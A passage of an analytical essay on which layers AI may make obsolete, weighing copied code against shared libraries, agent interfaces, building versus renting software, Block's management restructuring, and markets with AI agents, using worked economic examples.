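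Copying code would not have kept the attackers out of LiteLLM, because they got in through a security scanner. A scanner is useful because people keep updating it to detect newly discovered flaws, and an agent can't reproduce that by copying ten lines once. Better publishing practices also have limits. After March, LiteLLM replaced its long-lived publishing passwords with short-lived ones, a change that *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* had described as eliminating this kind of attack entirely. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that LiteLLM packages were poisoned again in October, when attackers used stolen GitHub credentials to push and approve them.

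The worry about shared packages is sound, and copying is a sensible answer for ten lines that format a price, but copying gets harder as the function grows. The PyPI listing for *litelm* describes a slimmed-down replacement for LiteLLM, with about 2,000 lines and two direct dependencies, whereas LiteLLM brings in 86 megabytes of dependencies. According to a later version of the listing, litelm leaves out LiteLLM's router, proxy server, response caching and cost tracking. A team that needs none of these gives attackers a much smaller target by switching. But the team still relies on shared packages, because litelm is itself a package on PyPI and its two dependencies have dependencies of their own.

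### One flaw, a thousand shops

Honest mistakes are far more common in shared code than malware, and the comparison between a library and private copies has a different result for them.

Suppose a thousand shops need a function that checks whether a "payment received" message really came from the payment company. If the function has a certain flaw, anyone can forge the message and get a free kettle. Suppose also that whoever writes the function, a library's maintainers or one shop's agent, has a 2% chance of including the flaw. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

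On average, 20 of the thousand shops are vulnerable either way. With one shared library, there is a 98% chance that no shop is vulnerable and a 2% chance that all of them are. With private copies, at least one shop is almost certainly vulnerable, but the number will rarely exceed 35. An insurer who has to pay for all the kettles would prefer private copies. A single shop that cares only about its own losses has no reason yet to prefer either.

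The difference comes from how quickly someone finds the flaw. Suppose each vulnerable shop has a 1% chance per month of noticing it, through a test, an audit or missing stock. When a thousand shops share the library, at least one will almost certainly notice within a month. If everyone installs the repair during the following month, the average exposure is 2% × 1,000 shops × 2 months, or 40 shop-months. A shop with a private copy takes 100 months on average to notice its own flaw, so the exposure is 20 shops × 100 months, or 2,000 shop-months. The average exposure is therefore fifty times lower with the shared library, although its code was no better.

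This arithmetic underlies Sul and Ré's remark that when ten teams have ten private versions, their problems "don't stratify", meaning that nothing one team learns builds up for the others.

AI changes several of these numbers. If each shop had an agent search its own code and the monthly chance of finding the flaw rose to 50%, the private copies would also come to 40 shop-months. This is an argument for copying, and it gets stronger as searches get cheaper. But a thousand shops would each have to pay for the search and act on the result, whereas a library has to be searched and fixed only once. The Next.js team also publishes security advisories that every user of the framework can act on, which nobody does for a function that exists in one shop.

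Attackers can use the same agents. A flaw in a popular library is worth much more to them than one in a single company's code, which they usually can't read. This favours private copies if the copies differ, but they may not. A thousand companies that ask the same model for the same function could easily get the same mistake, as when Cloudflare's agents repeated vulnerabilities that Next.js had once had. The companies would then all be vulnerable at once, as they would be with a library, but there would be no maintainer to fix the code and no list of who is running it.

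A fix to shared code protects only the users who install it. In March, the 40–50% of LiteLLM installs that took the newest version brought in malware, though installing the newest version is normally how users get fixes.

### When the method itself has to change

Even correct code sometimes has to be replaced. Encryption is the clearest case, because a method that was safe when somebody wrote the program can become unsafe as mathematics and computers improve. In August 2024 NIST, the US standards agency, published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, meaning methods designed to withstand attacks from both quantum and ordinary computers. Governments and companies have to move a huge number of programs to such methods.

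Cryptographic agility is the ability to make such a switch without rebuilding everything around it. It depends largely on where a program specifies the method. If the kettle shop's code calls a library to sign an order without specifying the method, the library's maintainers can change the method while keeping the call the same. The shop then installs the update and checks that the payment company can read the new signatures. If the shop's own code implements the method, somebody has to find every place that does so.

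The details of a signature method can spread throughout a program. A signature is 64 bytes long with Ed25519, a widely used older method, and 3,309 bytes with ML-DSA-65, a version of one of the new standards. A program that set aside exactly 64 bytes for each signature in its database, messages and receipts will fail in all three places. A library may not prevent this, since the shop could have fixed the length in its own database, but it keeps the method and its repairs in one place.

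Private copies of cryptographic code would seem to make such a transition slower and leave more of it unfinished, though this is an inference from how the switch works rather than a measured result. Agents could do a lot of the searching and rewriting, so a team that knew where all its copies were might manage quite well, but a team that had forgotten one would be in trouble. Few people would choose to copy encryption code, and yoink's rule about primitives would presumably exclude it. But other code also depends on details that outsiders change on their own schedule, such as tax rates, postal formats and the payment company's error codes.

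### Why agents need interfaces too

The payment company has its own schedule, and the shop can't rewrite the company's software. Suppose the shop's agent sends a request to charge 3000, meaning 30 euros in cents, and the company's agent reads it as 3,000 euros. Both readings are reasonable, and however capable the agents are, neither can settle on its own which reading the other will use. They could ask each other every time, but it would be less wasteful to write the answer down, and that written agreement would be an interface.

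Two agents that can talk to each other may not need interfaces as rigid as those ordinary programs use today. If the company renames a field from `amount` to `total`, an agent can probably work out what happened, where a conventional program would stop. The two sides would still have to agree on what a request commits each of them to.

Hiding detail also makes agents cheaper to run, because AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than an average English word. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once. Cloudflare ran into these limits when it wanted agents to control its services, because its API has over 2,500 endpoints, each a separate kind of request, such as listing a site's firewall rules. The table below shows how much an agent would have to read before doing any work. The first figure comes from Glama's *Cloudflare MCP Server*, a copy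 of the project's own notes, and the others come from Cloudflare's documentation.

| What the agent receives | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The raw specification of the API | about 2,000,000 |
| 2,594 separate tools, fully described | about 1,170,000 |
| The same tools, with only the required inputs | about 244,000 |
| Two tools, one to search and one to act | about 1,000 |

In *Code Mode*, Carey explains how the two tools work. The agent writes a short program that searches the specification on Cloudflare's servers and returns only the matching endpoints, then writes another that calls them. In Carey's example, a user asks for protection against a flood of malicious traffic. In four calls, the agent finds ten relevant endpoints, looks up the options for one, lists the existing rules and opens the relevant ones.

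At an assumed price of five dollars per million tokens, the full set of tools would cost $5.85 each time an agent read it, and the two tools would cost half a cent. This comparison slightly overstates the savings, because every search result adds tokens and software can often reuse already processed text at a discount, but the gap is still very large. Even a model that could hold the whole specification would be better off not reading most of it, so the layer here saves money rather than compensating for limited memory.

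Cloudflare did replace many specialised layers with one general layer for agents that can write their own programs. It had been building and maintaining a separate set of tools by hand for each product, and these could not keep up with the whole API. The new layer also limits the agent's programs by running them in a sandbox, a sealed-off space with no files to read, and by allowing them only the permissions the customer has granted.

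### What a subscription pays for

In December 2024 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted that business applications would probably collapse as AI agents took over. He reasoned that most of them are databases with some business rules on top, and that an agent could apply those rules itself across many databases.

The kettle shop rents a customer-service application that stores complaints and refunds and requires a manager to approve any refund above 100 euros. An agent could apply this rule without the application's screens and menus. But if the shop runs several agents, they all have to follow the same rule, and two of them must not refund the same order. The safest place for such a rule is next to the data, where no agent can skip it. Nadella could therefore be right about the screens, and even about most of the rules, while a smaller layer remains underneath.

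Whether the shop should build that layer or rent it is an old question in economics. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, write out the cost of building as

C = B + V + M + Σ(h + m) + λF

Here *B* is the cost of writing the software, *V* of verifying it and *M* of moving the data across. The sum adds up hosting (*h*) and maintenance (*m*) for each month of use, and *λF* is the expected cost of failure. Against this stand the subscription fees plus the costs of connecting the product, administering it and being locked in. With some invented figures for the shop over three years, the comparison might look like this:

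| Cost over three years | Renting | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Fees, at €400 a month | €14,400 | – |
| Connecting and administering | €1,600 | – |
| Writing | – | €1,500 |
| Verifying | – | €3,000 |
| Moving the data | – | €1,000 |
| Hosting and maintenance, at €300 a month | – | €10,800 |
| Expected cost of failure (2% chance of losing €50,000) | – | €1,000 |
| Total | €16,000 | €17,300 |

If AI made writing the software free, building would cost €15,800, only slightly less than the alternative. If AI instead halved the monthly upkeep, building would cost €11,900 and be much cheaper than the alternative. Demonstrations of AI building an application in a weekend mostly concern *B*, which is often among the smaller numbers in the column.

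The rest of the subscription fee pays for things that demonstrations don't include. The vendor has staff on call to fix the service when it fails at night. It may also have data that the shop lacks, such as which complaints tend to turn out to be fraud across thousands of shops. It keeps up with privacy law in each country where it sells and can show an auditor that it has done so. The shop also has a contract with somebody it can sue, which it wouldn't have if it built its own application. That last benefit is often smaller than buyers think, because many software contracts cap the vendor's liability at around a year's fees.

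Malo and colleagues collected mixed evidence on whether organisations are building software instead of buying it. In a mid-2026 McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because its own staff could build the same thing with coding agents. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, most developers who build software in-house were writing small scripts or tools for their own team, and only 18.6% said they were replacing a paid vendor.

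The spending figures don't show firms replacing packaged software with their own. Packaged software rose from 46.3% of US software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms build for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. But the figures predate the much better agents of 2026. They also value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they won't reflect the increase if the same staff now build five times as much. A customer could also get a discount just by threatening to build its own software, and none of these sources would count that as a cancellation.

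The Craft suite is a recent open-source attempt to replace paid products by rebuilding Photoshop, Word, Excel, AutoCAD and eight other applications. In 12 days of public work, mostly with help from AI, its contributors produced about 2.6 million lines of code and 30,928 test functions. The median application is 50% ready for real work, according to the project's own roadmaps. Malo and colleagues also mention Lucid, a software company whose product team built its own customer research tool instead of buying one. The team then had to deal with usage costs, code review, security work and uncertain maintenance, which are most of the other terms in the formula.

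### Who looks after the shared code

The comparison so far assumes that the shared libraries will still exist. Many are open source, so anyone may use and change the code for free, and their maintainers often earn little or nothing from it directly. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) lists what maintainers get instead: reputation, job offers, consulting work, and sales of paid extras to people who come to read the documentation. Agents use the libraries but don't offer the maintainers jobs or consulting work.

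Downloads of Tailwind, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, kept rising, but its creator said that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. Public discussion of faults has been disappearing too. Malo and colleagues found that programmers asked 986 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, compared with a monthly average of 112,934 in 2022. Part of that decline began before ChatGPT. Other users and maintainers can no longer read most of the questions that programmers now ask elsewhere.

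Koren and colleagues built an economic model to work out where this leads. Developers pay to write a package, find out how good it is, and share it only if they expect enough reward from its users. The number of packages they share is

mₛ = π / (τΛ^σ)

where *π* is the reward per user, *τ* is the cost of packaging and maintaining the code, *σ* measures how readily users switch from one package to another, and *Λ* depends on how unequal packages are in quality. Suppose that people use packages through agents a fraction *v* of the time, and that only direct use brings any reward. Then *π* falls to 1 − *v* of its old value. When agents handle half of all use, developers share half as many packages.

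Agents also benefit users by making software easier to use. In the model, this gain is a factor of (1 − *v*)^(−1/θ), where *v* is the share of use that goes through agents and *θ* measures how readily people switch between using a package themselves and using it through an agent. If *θ* is 3.5, the value Koren and colleagues use to draw their adoption curve, and half of all use goes through agents, the added convenience makes users 22% better off. But if *σ* is 3, for example, having half as many packages to choose from makes them 21% worse off. Multiplying the two effects leaves users about 3% worse off overall, before counting the fall in average quality that the model also predicts.

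The result depends on *θ* being larger than *σ*. If it were smaller, the same equations would imply that users become better off as agents spread. Koren and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that two ways of using one package are closer substitutes than two different packages, and that people took up AI coding very quickly. Their defense was reasonable in January 2026, but agents may be changing *σ* as well. An agent that can replace one library with another in an afternoon makes packages much easier to substitute. That would weaken the result, but probably not the maintainers' complaint.

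The assumption about pay matters at least as much. If only professional developers use AI and everyone else still deals with projects directly, the model predicts better software and no fewer packages. Companies that pay for support by contract keep paying even when an agent reads the manual, and large enterprises made up more than 69% of the market for open-source services in 2022. The danger is greatest for projects like Tailwind, which rely on people seeing them. Agents could also reduce the cost *τ* by doing some of the maintenance. In the formula, halving *τ* restores the original number of packages, although their average quality still falls.

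Copying code harms the library in a way that doesn't affect the kettle shop. A shop that copies a function and later finds a fault in it will repair its own copy, and the library's maintainers will never hear about it. Agents could make up for some of this by reporting each fault to the original project with a proposed fix. The maintainers would then have to check a great many reports from strangers' agents, and hardly anyone pays them to do that now.

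## Judging management hierarchies and markets

A software library decays when its maintainers no longer have a reason to repair it. Management hierarchies and markets consist of people, so they depend even more on people having reasons to do their work. AI could plausibly replace them if all they do is carry information, but if they also motivate people, an AI's greater knowledge won't be enough to replace them.

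### Hierarchy as a way of routing information

Dorsey and Botha trace company hierarchies back to the Roman army. Eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader. Ten tents formed a century, six centuries a cohort, and ten cohorts a legion of roughly 5,000. They call this structure an "information routing protocol" and say the Romans needed it because one leader can manage only about three to eight people, a limit known as the span of control. Companies inherited the design through the Prussian general staff and the American railroads. They also inherited its trade-off, since narrower spans require more levels, which slow information down.

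If each leader manages *s* people, *L* levels of leaders can cover *s*^*L* people at the bottom. When each leader manages 8 people, four levels cover 4,096 people and five cover 32,768, so a workforce of 5,000 needs five levels. When each leader manages 100, two levels cover 10,000, so the same workforce needs only two.

| People per leader | Levels of leaders above 5,000 people | Leaders in total |
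|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2,503 |
| 8 | 5 | 717 |
| 50 | 3 | 103 |
| 100 | 2 | 51 |

Munis reported that Meta's AI team had 50 employees per manager, which is an unusual span. The Romans themselves exceeded the supposed limit, because a centurion looked after ten tents and a legion's commander had ten cohorts.

Increasing the number of people each leader manages from 8 to 100 would remove more than nine in ten leaders. It would also cut the time each remaining leader has per person from five hours a week to 24 minutes. Whether that matters depends on how leaders used that time.

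Dorsey and Botha think managers spent most of their time finding out what a team was doing and passing that information up and down the chain. Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, plans, code and problems already exist as machine-readable records. AI can use these records to maintain a "company world model", a continuously updated picture of what people are building, what is stuck and where the money and staff are. Everyone can consult it, so nobody has to wait for a manager to pass on the information.

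A second model covers Block's customers. The company sees many purchases from both sides, because consumers use its Cash App and shops use its payment service, Square. In the essay's example, the system recognises that a restaurant is about to run short of cash in a slow season, puts together a short-term loan, and offers it before the owner thinks to look for one. No product manager decided to build that offer. If the system wants to offer something that Block can't provide, Block learns what to build next.

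That leaves three roles for people. Individual contributors build and run a part of the system. Directly responsible individuals own a problem or a customer outcome, perhaps for 90 days, with authority to draw on several teams. For example, one might work on the problem of too many shops of a certain kind leaving Square. Player-coaches help colleagues develop while still doing the work themselves.

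So Dorsey and Botha propose less than their conclusion about middle management might suggest. They would keep someone responsible for each outcome and someone to look after people's growth. They would also leave ethical decisions, new kinds of situations and the highest-stakes choices to people. Even the Roman commanders they describe "held defined authority" as well as passing on information.

Dorsey and Botha acknowledge that earlier attempts to do without conventional hierarchy ran into trouble. Spotify organised itself in small autonomous squads but moved back towards conventional management as it grew. Zappos abolished management titles and lost many of its staff. Valve's structure without formal ranks was hard to extend beyond a few hundred people. Dorsey and Botha conclude that these companies lacked a technology that could route information as a hierarchy does. But the attempts could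 also have failed because hierarchy did other jobs that the companies left undone. Torniai takes this view in *Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, arguing that hierarchy also gives people predictability, status and a clear idea of who decides.

### What Block's results can show

On 26 February 2026, Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. By May, Block was telling shareholders in a letter included in its *Form 8-K* (2026) that each engineer was making more than 2.5 times as many changes to live code in mid-April as in January. Block also reported that the share of changes that caused an incident had fallen by over 70% since the first quarter of 2025, and that its agent Builderbot was making 15% of the changes, with people deciding only whether to release them.

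These are Block's own figures, and they have more than one explanation. If the engineers who left had been making fewer changes than those who stayed, the average would have risen without anyone working differently. If engineering shrank by the same 40% as the company, 2.5 times as many changes per engineer is only about 1.5 times as many in total. Counting code changes also doesn't measure how large or useful they are. Block credits the fall in incidents to a wider effort on reliability as well as to AI. Most of the quarter had passed before the layoffs, so the new structure can't have caused much of that fall.

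The financial results come from audited accounts or filings and are harder to flatter, but they mainly measure the business:

| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $2.66 billion | 18% |
| October–December 2025 | $2.87 billion | 24% |
| January–March 2026 | $2.91 billion | 27% |
| July–September 2026 | $3.24 billion | 22% |

PYMNTS's *Block’s Third Quarter Puts Spotlight on FinTech Realities, Not Crypto Dreams* and Munis's article together show that Block's growth was already speeding up before the cuts. Growth had slowed somewhat by the third quarter of 2026. Much of it came from lending. Block's consumer lending grew by 82% in the first quarter and 40% in the third.

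Adjusted operating income, which leaves out items such as restructuring, looks more impressive. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) reports that it rose from $480 million to $923 million in the third quarter. *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) credits this almost entirely to Cash App's lending. By a rough calculation, the cuts played a larger part. Gross profit rose by about $580 million and losses on loans and transactions rose by about $240 million, so together they explain about $340 million of the $443 million increase. The other $100 million or so must have come from lower costs elsewhere. Much of that could be product development, where spending fell by 11% to $636 million, according to *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (商傳媒, 2026).

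Without the cuts, costs would probably have grown with the business, so $100 million may be too low. Block expects to save $800–900 million a year, or a little over $200 million a quarter, which would be about half of the increase. The cuts therefore seem to account for between a quarter and half of the increase. That is a substantial saving, after $495 million in restructuring charges, and the company kept growing with far fewer people.

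A company that cuts 40% of its staff saves on wages whether or not it removes a level of management, so the savings are little evidence about hierarchy. The accounts also don't separate managers from everyone else who left. A better test would reorganise some divisions before others and compare how quickly each made decisions, how often it reversed them and how many good people resigned.

On 4 November, the day after it published those results, Block told more employees that it was cutting their jobs. According to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by *Business Insider*, the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations and training content, and Block did not disclose the number. In February, Dorsey had defended making one large cut by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. In the new notice, Block mentioned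 better tools for routine tasks but not AI specifically.

The company has also begun selling its way of working. In July it released Buzz, a workspace that employees share with AI agents. *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Buzz logs every agent's actions under the agent's own identity. In November Block launched Builderlab, a platform for other businesses. *Block Builderlab Launch Event 2026* (Faye, 2026) describes its agents as named, auditable teammates. Dorsey had already claimed in August that others could copy Block's strategy, according to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026). Block now has a commercial interest in that claim, because it expected its first direct revenue from AI tools in the last quarter of 2026.

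The products also suggest that an organisation that removes managers still needs to know who did what. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told a conference in October that she expects agents to appear on company organisation charts and to need developing over time, much like people (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*). On that forecast, companies would still use organisation charts.

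### Why companies exist

Dorsey and Botha take the company for granted and ask how to organise it. The economist Ronald Coase asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why so many people work under a boss if prices can coordinate strangers. He answered that using a market has costs, because somebody has to find out the prices, negotiate a deal and write a contract for each exchange. An employee instead agrees once to follow instructions within certain limits. A company grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task from outside.

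Suppose the kettle shop spends €2 per delivery on finding a courier, agreeing a price and checking the result. Employing its own driver would cost €1.50 per delivery in planning and supervision. If the driving costs the same either way, the shop should employ the driver.

If AI cuts the cost of using the market by 90% and the cost of supervision by half, arranging a courier costs 20 cents and supervising the driver costs 75 cents, so the shop should buy deliveries from outside. If the reductions are reversed, arranging a courier costs €1 and supervising the driver costs 15 cents, so the shop should keep the driver and perhaps take on other work it used to buy. Coase noted that an invention such as the telephone could make firms larger or smaller, depending on which cost it reduced more.

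Block's world model is meant to make organising inside a company cheaper, while AI agents that shop and negotiate make markets cheaper to use. Coase's theory doesn't determine which effect will be stronger. noeticengines, in *When everything becomes less hard*, expects companies to need far fewer people but to survive as owners of things that intelligence can't replace, such as factories, licences, brands and rights to data. On this view, a very large company could be a small group of people who hold the assets and sign the contracts, while AI does most of the work under them.

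### Managers as people who know the answer

Information technology has already changed management hierarchies, and *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Luis Garicano, 2000) offers a theory of how. It treats managers as specialists in rare problems. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who solves some and passes the hardest further up. This reduces how much people have to learn, because only a few of them need to know how to solve the rare problems.

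A simple version of the model gives the span of control. Say that each worker meets one problem a day and solves a share *q* of them. The manager needs *h* of a day to deal with each problem that comes up. The manager's time runs out when the number of workers reaches

s = 1 / ((1 − q) × h)

If workers solve 75% of their problems and a manager needs half a day for each of the others, the manager's span is 1 / (0.25 × 0.5) = 8 workers. The span could rise to 100 in two different ways. Workers could solve 98% of problems themselves, perhaps because each has an AI that can supply the answers. Or they could keep passing up a quarter of their problems to a manager who uses AI summaries to answer each one in 4% of a day, or about 20 minutes.

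The company looks equally flat on a chart either way, but different people make the decisions. Making knowledge easier to acquire lets workers decide more for themselves. Easier communication gives them less reason to learn, since they can quickly ask someone else, and moves decisions towards the top. If workers in the 20-minute company stopped learning and solved only half their problems, the span would fall from 100 to 50.

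*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2014) found this difference in data on manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. Tools that gave people easier access to knowledge, such as design software for production workers, were associated with more autonomy. Planning software for plant managers was associated with both more autonomy and wider spans of control. Company intranets, which make communication easier, were associated with less autonomy. These are only associations, and firms that already trusted their workers may have bought different software.

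A world model gives every employee context that used to belong to managers, which is the effect Dorsey and Botha stress and expect in their essay. But the same model also lets the chief executive see what everybody is doing and send instructions to anyone.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) extends this kind of model to AI that can do a worker's or manager's job, not just assist with it. If autonomous AI knows roughly as much as the people who do routine work, it pushes them into solving exceptions, and firms become smaller and less decentralised. If it knows as much as the people who solve exceptions, humans move towards routine work and consult the AI, and firms become larger and more decentralised. Autonomous AI produces more in total than AI that can only advise, but it mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only advise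 helps the least knowledgeable most.

Today's agents can do routine programming and answer hard questions about it, so the more advanced case is probably the relevant one for software. In this model, AI that knows enough takes over the exceptions and people handle the ordinary work. Dorsey and Botha instead put people at the "edge" of the company, partly to deal with novel situations. Their arrangement makes sense if AI's knowledge has gaps in unusual cases, or if the company wants a person to make those calls for some reason other than knowledge.

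### Effort, disputes and authority

Both models assume, in effect, that everyone in a company wants the same thing. Real employees have their own goals, such as promotions, interesting projects and time at home, and some of what managers do is a result of those goals.

Effort is the clearest example. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) shows why members of a group that simply shares what it produces tend to work too little when nobody can tell who contributed what. Suppose ten colleagues split their profit equally, and one of them could earn the team another €50 by staying an extra hour. That colleague would get only €5 of it, so if they value the hour at €20, they will go home, even though the team as a whole would gain if they stayed.

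Better information can fix some of this. If AI could work out from the records that the extra hour was worth €50, the company could pay for it directly and would need fewer supervisors. noeticengines accepts that superintelligent systems would make such tracing easy but expects people to aim at whatever the system measures. If the company rewards on-time delivery, deliveries will be on time even if quality suffers. Somebody then has to do the manager's job of deciding whether the measure still reflects what the company wants.

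Disputes are harder for a world model to settle. One directly responsible individual at Block might be trying to stop restaurants leaving Square while another is trying to reduce bad loans. Both might want the same three engineers for the next 90 days, and under the essay's proposal each has full authority to take the people they need. They can use the model to see how many engineers there are, what each project needs and what it's likely to earn. But if they disagree about whether growth or caution matters more this year, more detail won't make them agree. Dorsey and Botha say the structure of responsible individuals "handles strategy and priority", but don't explain what happens when two of these people want incompatible things.

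Torniai raises the related problem that the essay describes no formal way for the responsible person to escalate a disagreement with the model's recommendation. It also describes no one who checks whether the model's priorities have drifted. A company could add both, but doing so would restore a small part of the hierarchy, one that was never meant to carry information.

Oliver Williamson's *Comparative Economic Organization* (1991) points out that courts generally won't hear a dispute between two divisions of the same company, and describes a hierarchy as its own court of final appeal. A judge will hear a case about a late delivery between the kettle shop and its supplier, but if the shop's warehouse is late in supplying its own online store, the owner has to settle the dispute. Courts still wouldn't hear it if the owner lost the authority to do so.

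AI could still advise on such disputes, and the owner could promise to follow its advice. This might settle them faster and more fairly than many bosses do. It works because somebody with authority made the promise and the staff accept it, so the authority moves to whoever chose the AI and set its aims. For this reason, noeticengines expects meetings held to share information to disappear, while those held to make a decision legitimate continue.

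How much management AI can remove therefore depends on how much of it was routing information. A middle manager who spends the week compiling reports is in a very weak position, while one who mostly decides which of two good projects gets the staff is in a stronger one, regardless of how much either knows. A company can find out which kind of manager it has by recording for a month or two what people bring to their managers.

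### What a price carries

Prices look like the purest case of a layer that exists because people can't know everything. Friedrich Hayek explained in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) how a price summarises facts that no single person knows. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or a tin mine closes, the price of tin goes up. People who use tin then use less of it or switch to something else, and most of them don't need to know which event happened, or where. The change spreads to the substitutes and to whatever people make from them.

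This is cognitive offloading on a huge scale, so it seems open to the obsolescence argument. The Polish economist Oskar Lange made that argument long before modern AI. In the 1930s he proposed that a socialist planning board could set prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), published after his death, he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and wrote that a computer could now solve the underlying equations in less than a second.

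Lange's confidence about computing looks more reasonable now than it did to his critics. A whole economy is far bigger than anything he could have put on a computer in the 1960s, but large companies now plan the movement of millions of products, and AI can use information in ordinary language as well as in tables. Hayek's better objection was about where the numbers come from. Much of the knowledge that matters is about a particular time and place, such as a ship about to sail half empty. Its owner may know this for a day or two, and nobody writes it down.

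AI weakens this objection as well. More of daily life leaves a record than in 1945, and an AI could telephone every shipowner in the world each morning. But it would still need honest answers. Factories have a reason to exaggerate their need for steel if the planner allocates it by need, and steelmakers have a reason to exaggerate their costs if the planner reimburses them. A plan based on these answers can be badly wrong even if the planner makes no mistakes in computing it.

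Economists have since worked out how much is lost this way in some cases. Suppose one person owns a used bicycle and another might buy it. Each knows what the bicycle is worth to them, but knows only that its value to the other person is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €100. They should trade whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no procedure can guarantee this if both take part voluntarily and nobody outside pays a subsidy. In this example, even the best procedure produces a trade only when the buyer values the bicycle at least €25 more than the seller does, so a seller who would take €40 and a buyer who would pay €60 don't trade.

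Over many such pairs, 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but most of these offer small gains, so people lose about 16% of the possible gain. The proof already allows the procedure unlimited calculation, so a cleverer AI wouldn't help. The loss occurs because each side has a reason to distort the truth. The theorem applies to planners and markets alike, so it doesn't prove that markets are best. But it does show that the calculation Lange thought computers would handle was only part of the problem.

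An AI can learn what people value without asking them. Dorsey and Botha rely on this when they call money "the most honest signal in the world", pointing out that people lie in surveys but spending is a fact. Spending is an honest signal because people give up their own money at a real price. Block's customer model therefore uses information that the price layer produces, and would have much less to use if that layer disappeared.

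The signal may also become less reliable once people know how the model uses it. If a restaurant gets a cheap loan offer when its card payments fall, the owner can make them fall by asking some customers to pay cash. Lenders already face such tricks and can look for them, but then they have to guess at intentions again, as with a survey.

A price also gives people a reason to act on the information. When a shortage makes tin more expensive, a factory that keeps wasting it loses money. If an AI accurately announced the shortage instead, the factory could carry on as before, unless someone gave the AI the power to ration tin or fine people. That would replace the price with an authority, and people would want to know who controls it.

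### Markets with agents in them

The more immediate change is that AI takes part in markets. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, examine what happens when software agents search, negotiate and buy on people's behalf. Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025), in slides also titled *The Coasean Singularity*, point out that many of Coase's transaction costs are somebody's working time, so AI that does the work reduces them, perhaps radically. Their counterexample is the novelist Kurt Vonnegut's account of going out to buy envelopes, because he enjoyed the errand itself.

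Easier searching and haggling should make markets work better, but Shahidi and colleagues also expect new problems. If making an offer takes no effort, a seller may receive ten thousand offers from agents, most of them barely serious. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare, for example by moving part of the price into fees that appear late in the purchase. Shahidi and colleagues leave the overall effect on people's welfare as a question for experiments to answer.

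In one such experiment, described in *Project Deal*, Anthropic set up a market for real goods among its staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed each participant about which belongings they might sell and what they might like to buy. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* adds that 69 employees took part, each with $100 in gift cards, and that the interviews also covered target prices and how the agent should negotiate. The team turned each interview into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted items, made offers and haggled on Slack, a workplace messaging service, with no human help.

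They made 186 deals from more than 500 listings. The deals totaled just over $4,000, which was about $22 per deal and nearly 60% of all the money available. Afterwards the employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Many said they would pay for a service like this.

The agents removed nearly all the work of haggling, but each deal still had a price that two separate parties had to accept. Sellers also had good reason to tell their agent the lowest price they would take, because the agent worked for them and could keep the figure from the other side. If one AI had represented everybody and set the prices itself, as a central planner would, sellers would have had a reason to name a higher figure.

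In Project Deal, Anthropic ran four versions of a market in which AI agents represented employees, using different models. People with more advanced models got objectively better results, and those with weaker models didn't seem to notice, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic ran a pilot called Project Deal where AI agents represented employees* (2026). Customer satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent is doing well. To take a hypothetical example, someone whose agent sells a snowboard for $50 can't see that a better agent would have got $65. Comparing parallel markets is about the only way to find such a loss, and ordinary customers will never have that comparison.

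The participants all worked for the company that makes the agents, and colleagues have little reason to cheat one another. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal and colleagues (2025) simulated a market with less goodwill, where some agents represented customers and others represented businesses. The best models came close to ideal results when searching was easy, but did worse as the market grew. All of the models favoured the first proposal they received, so a business gained 10 to 30 times as much from answering quickly as from offering something better. Newer models may have less of this bias. If they don't, sellers will compete on speed, and prices will carry less information about quality than the tin price in Hayek's example carried about the scarcity of tin.

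A market's organisers can change its rules to prevent this, for instance by collecting all offers for an hour before any agent may accept one. Agents also make some rules practical that people would never have tolerated. A housing market could match tenants to flats far better if everyone ranked all 200 flats on offer. Hardly anybody would do that themselves, but an agent that has interviewed its owner could rank them in seconds. Shahidi and colleagues expect that learning people's preferences this easily will make more kinds of market workable, so AI may well lead people to build more elaborate layers between buyers and sellers than they have now.

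## Judging legal rules and public institutions

A speed limit of 70 km/h reduces a lot of information about a road to one number. Engineers looked at the bends, junctions and accident record, and lawmakers weighed drivers' time against injuries. The number is wrong for most drivers most of the time. It is too low for a skilled driver on a dry, empty road and too high for a beginner in fog. A more accurate law would have to cover the weather, the traffic, the tyres and the driver's experience, which would make it too long to read from a moving car.

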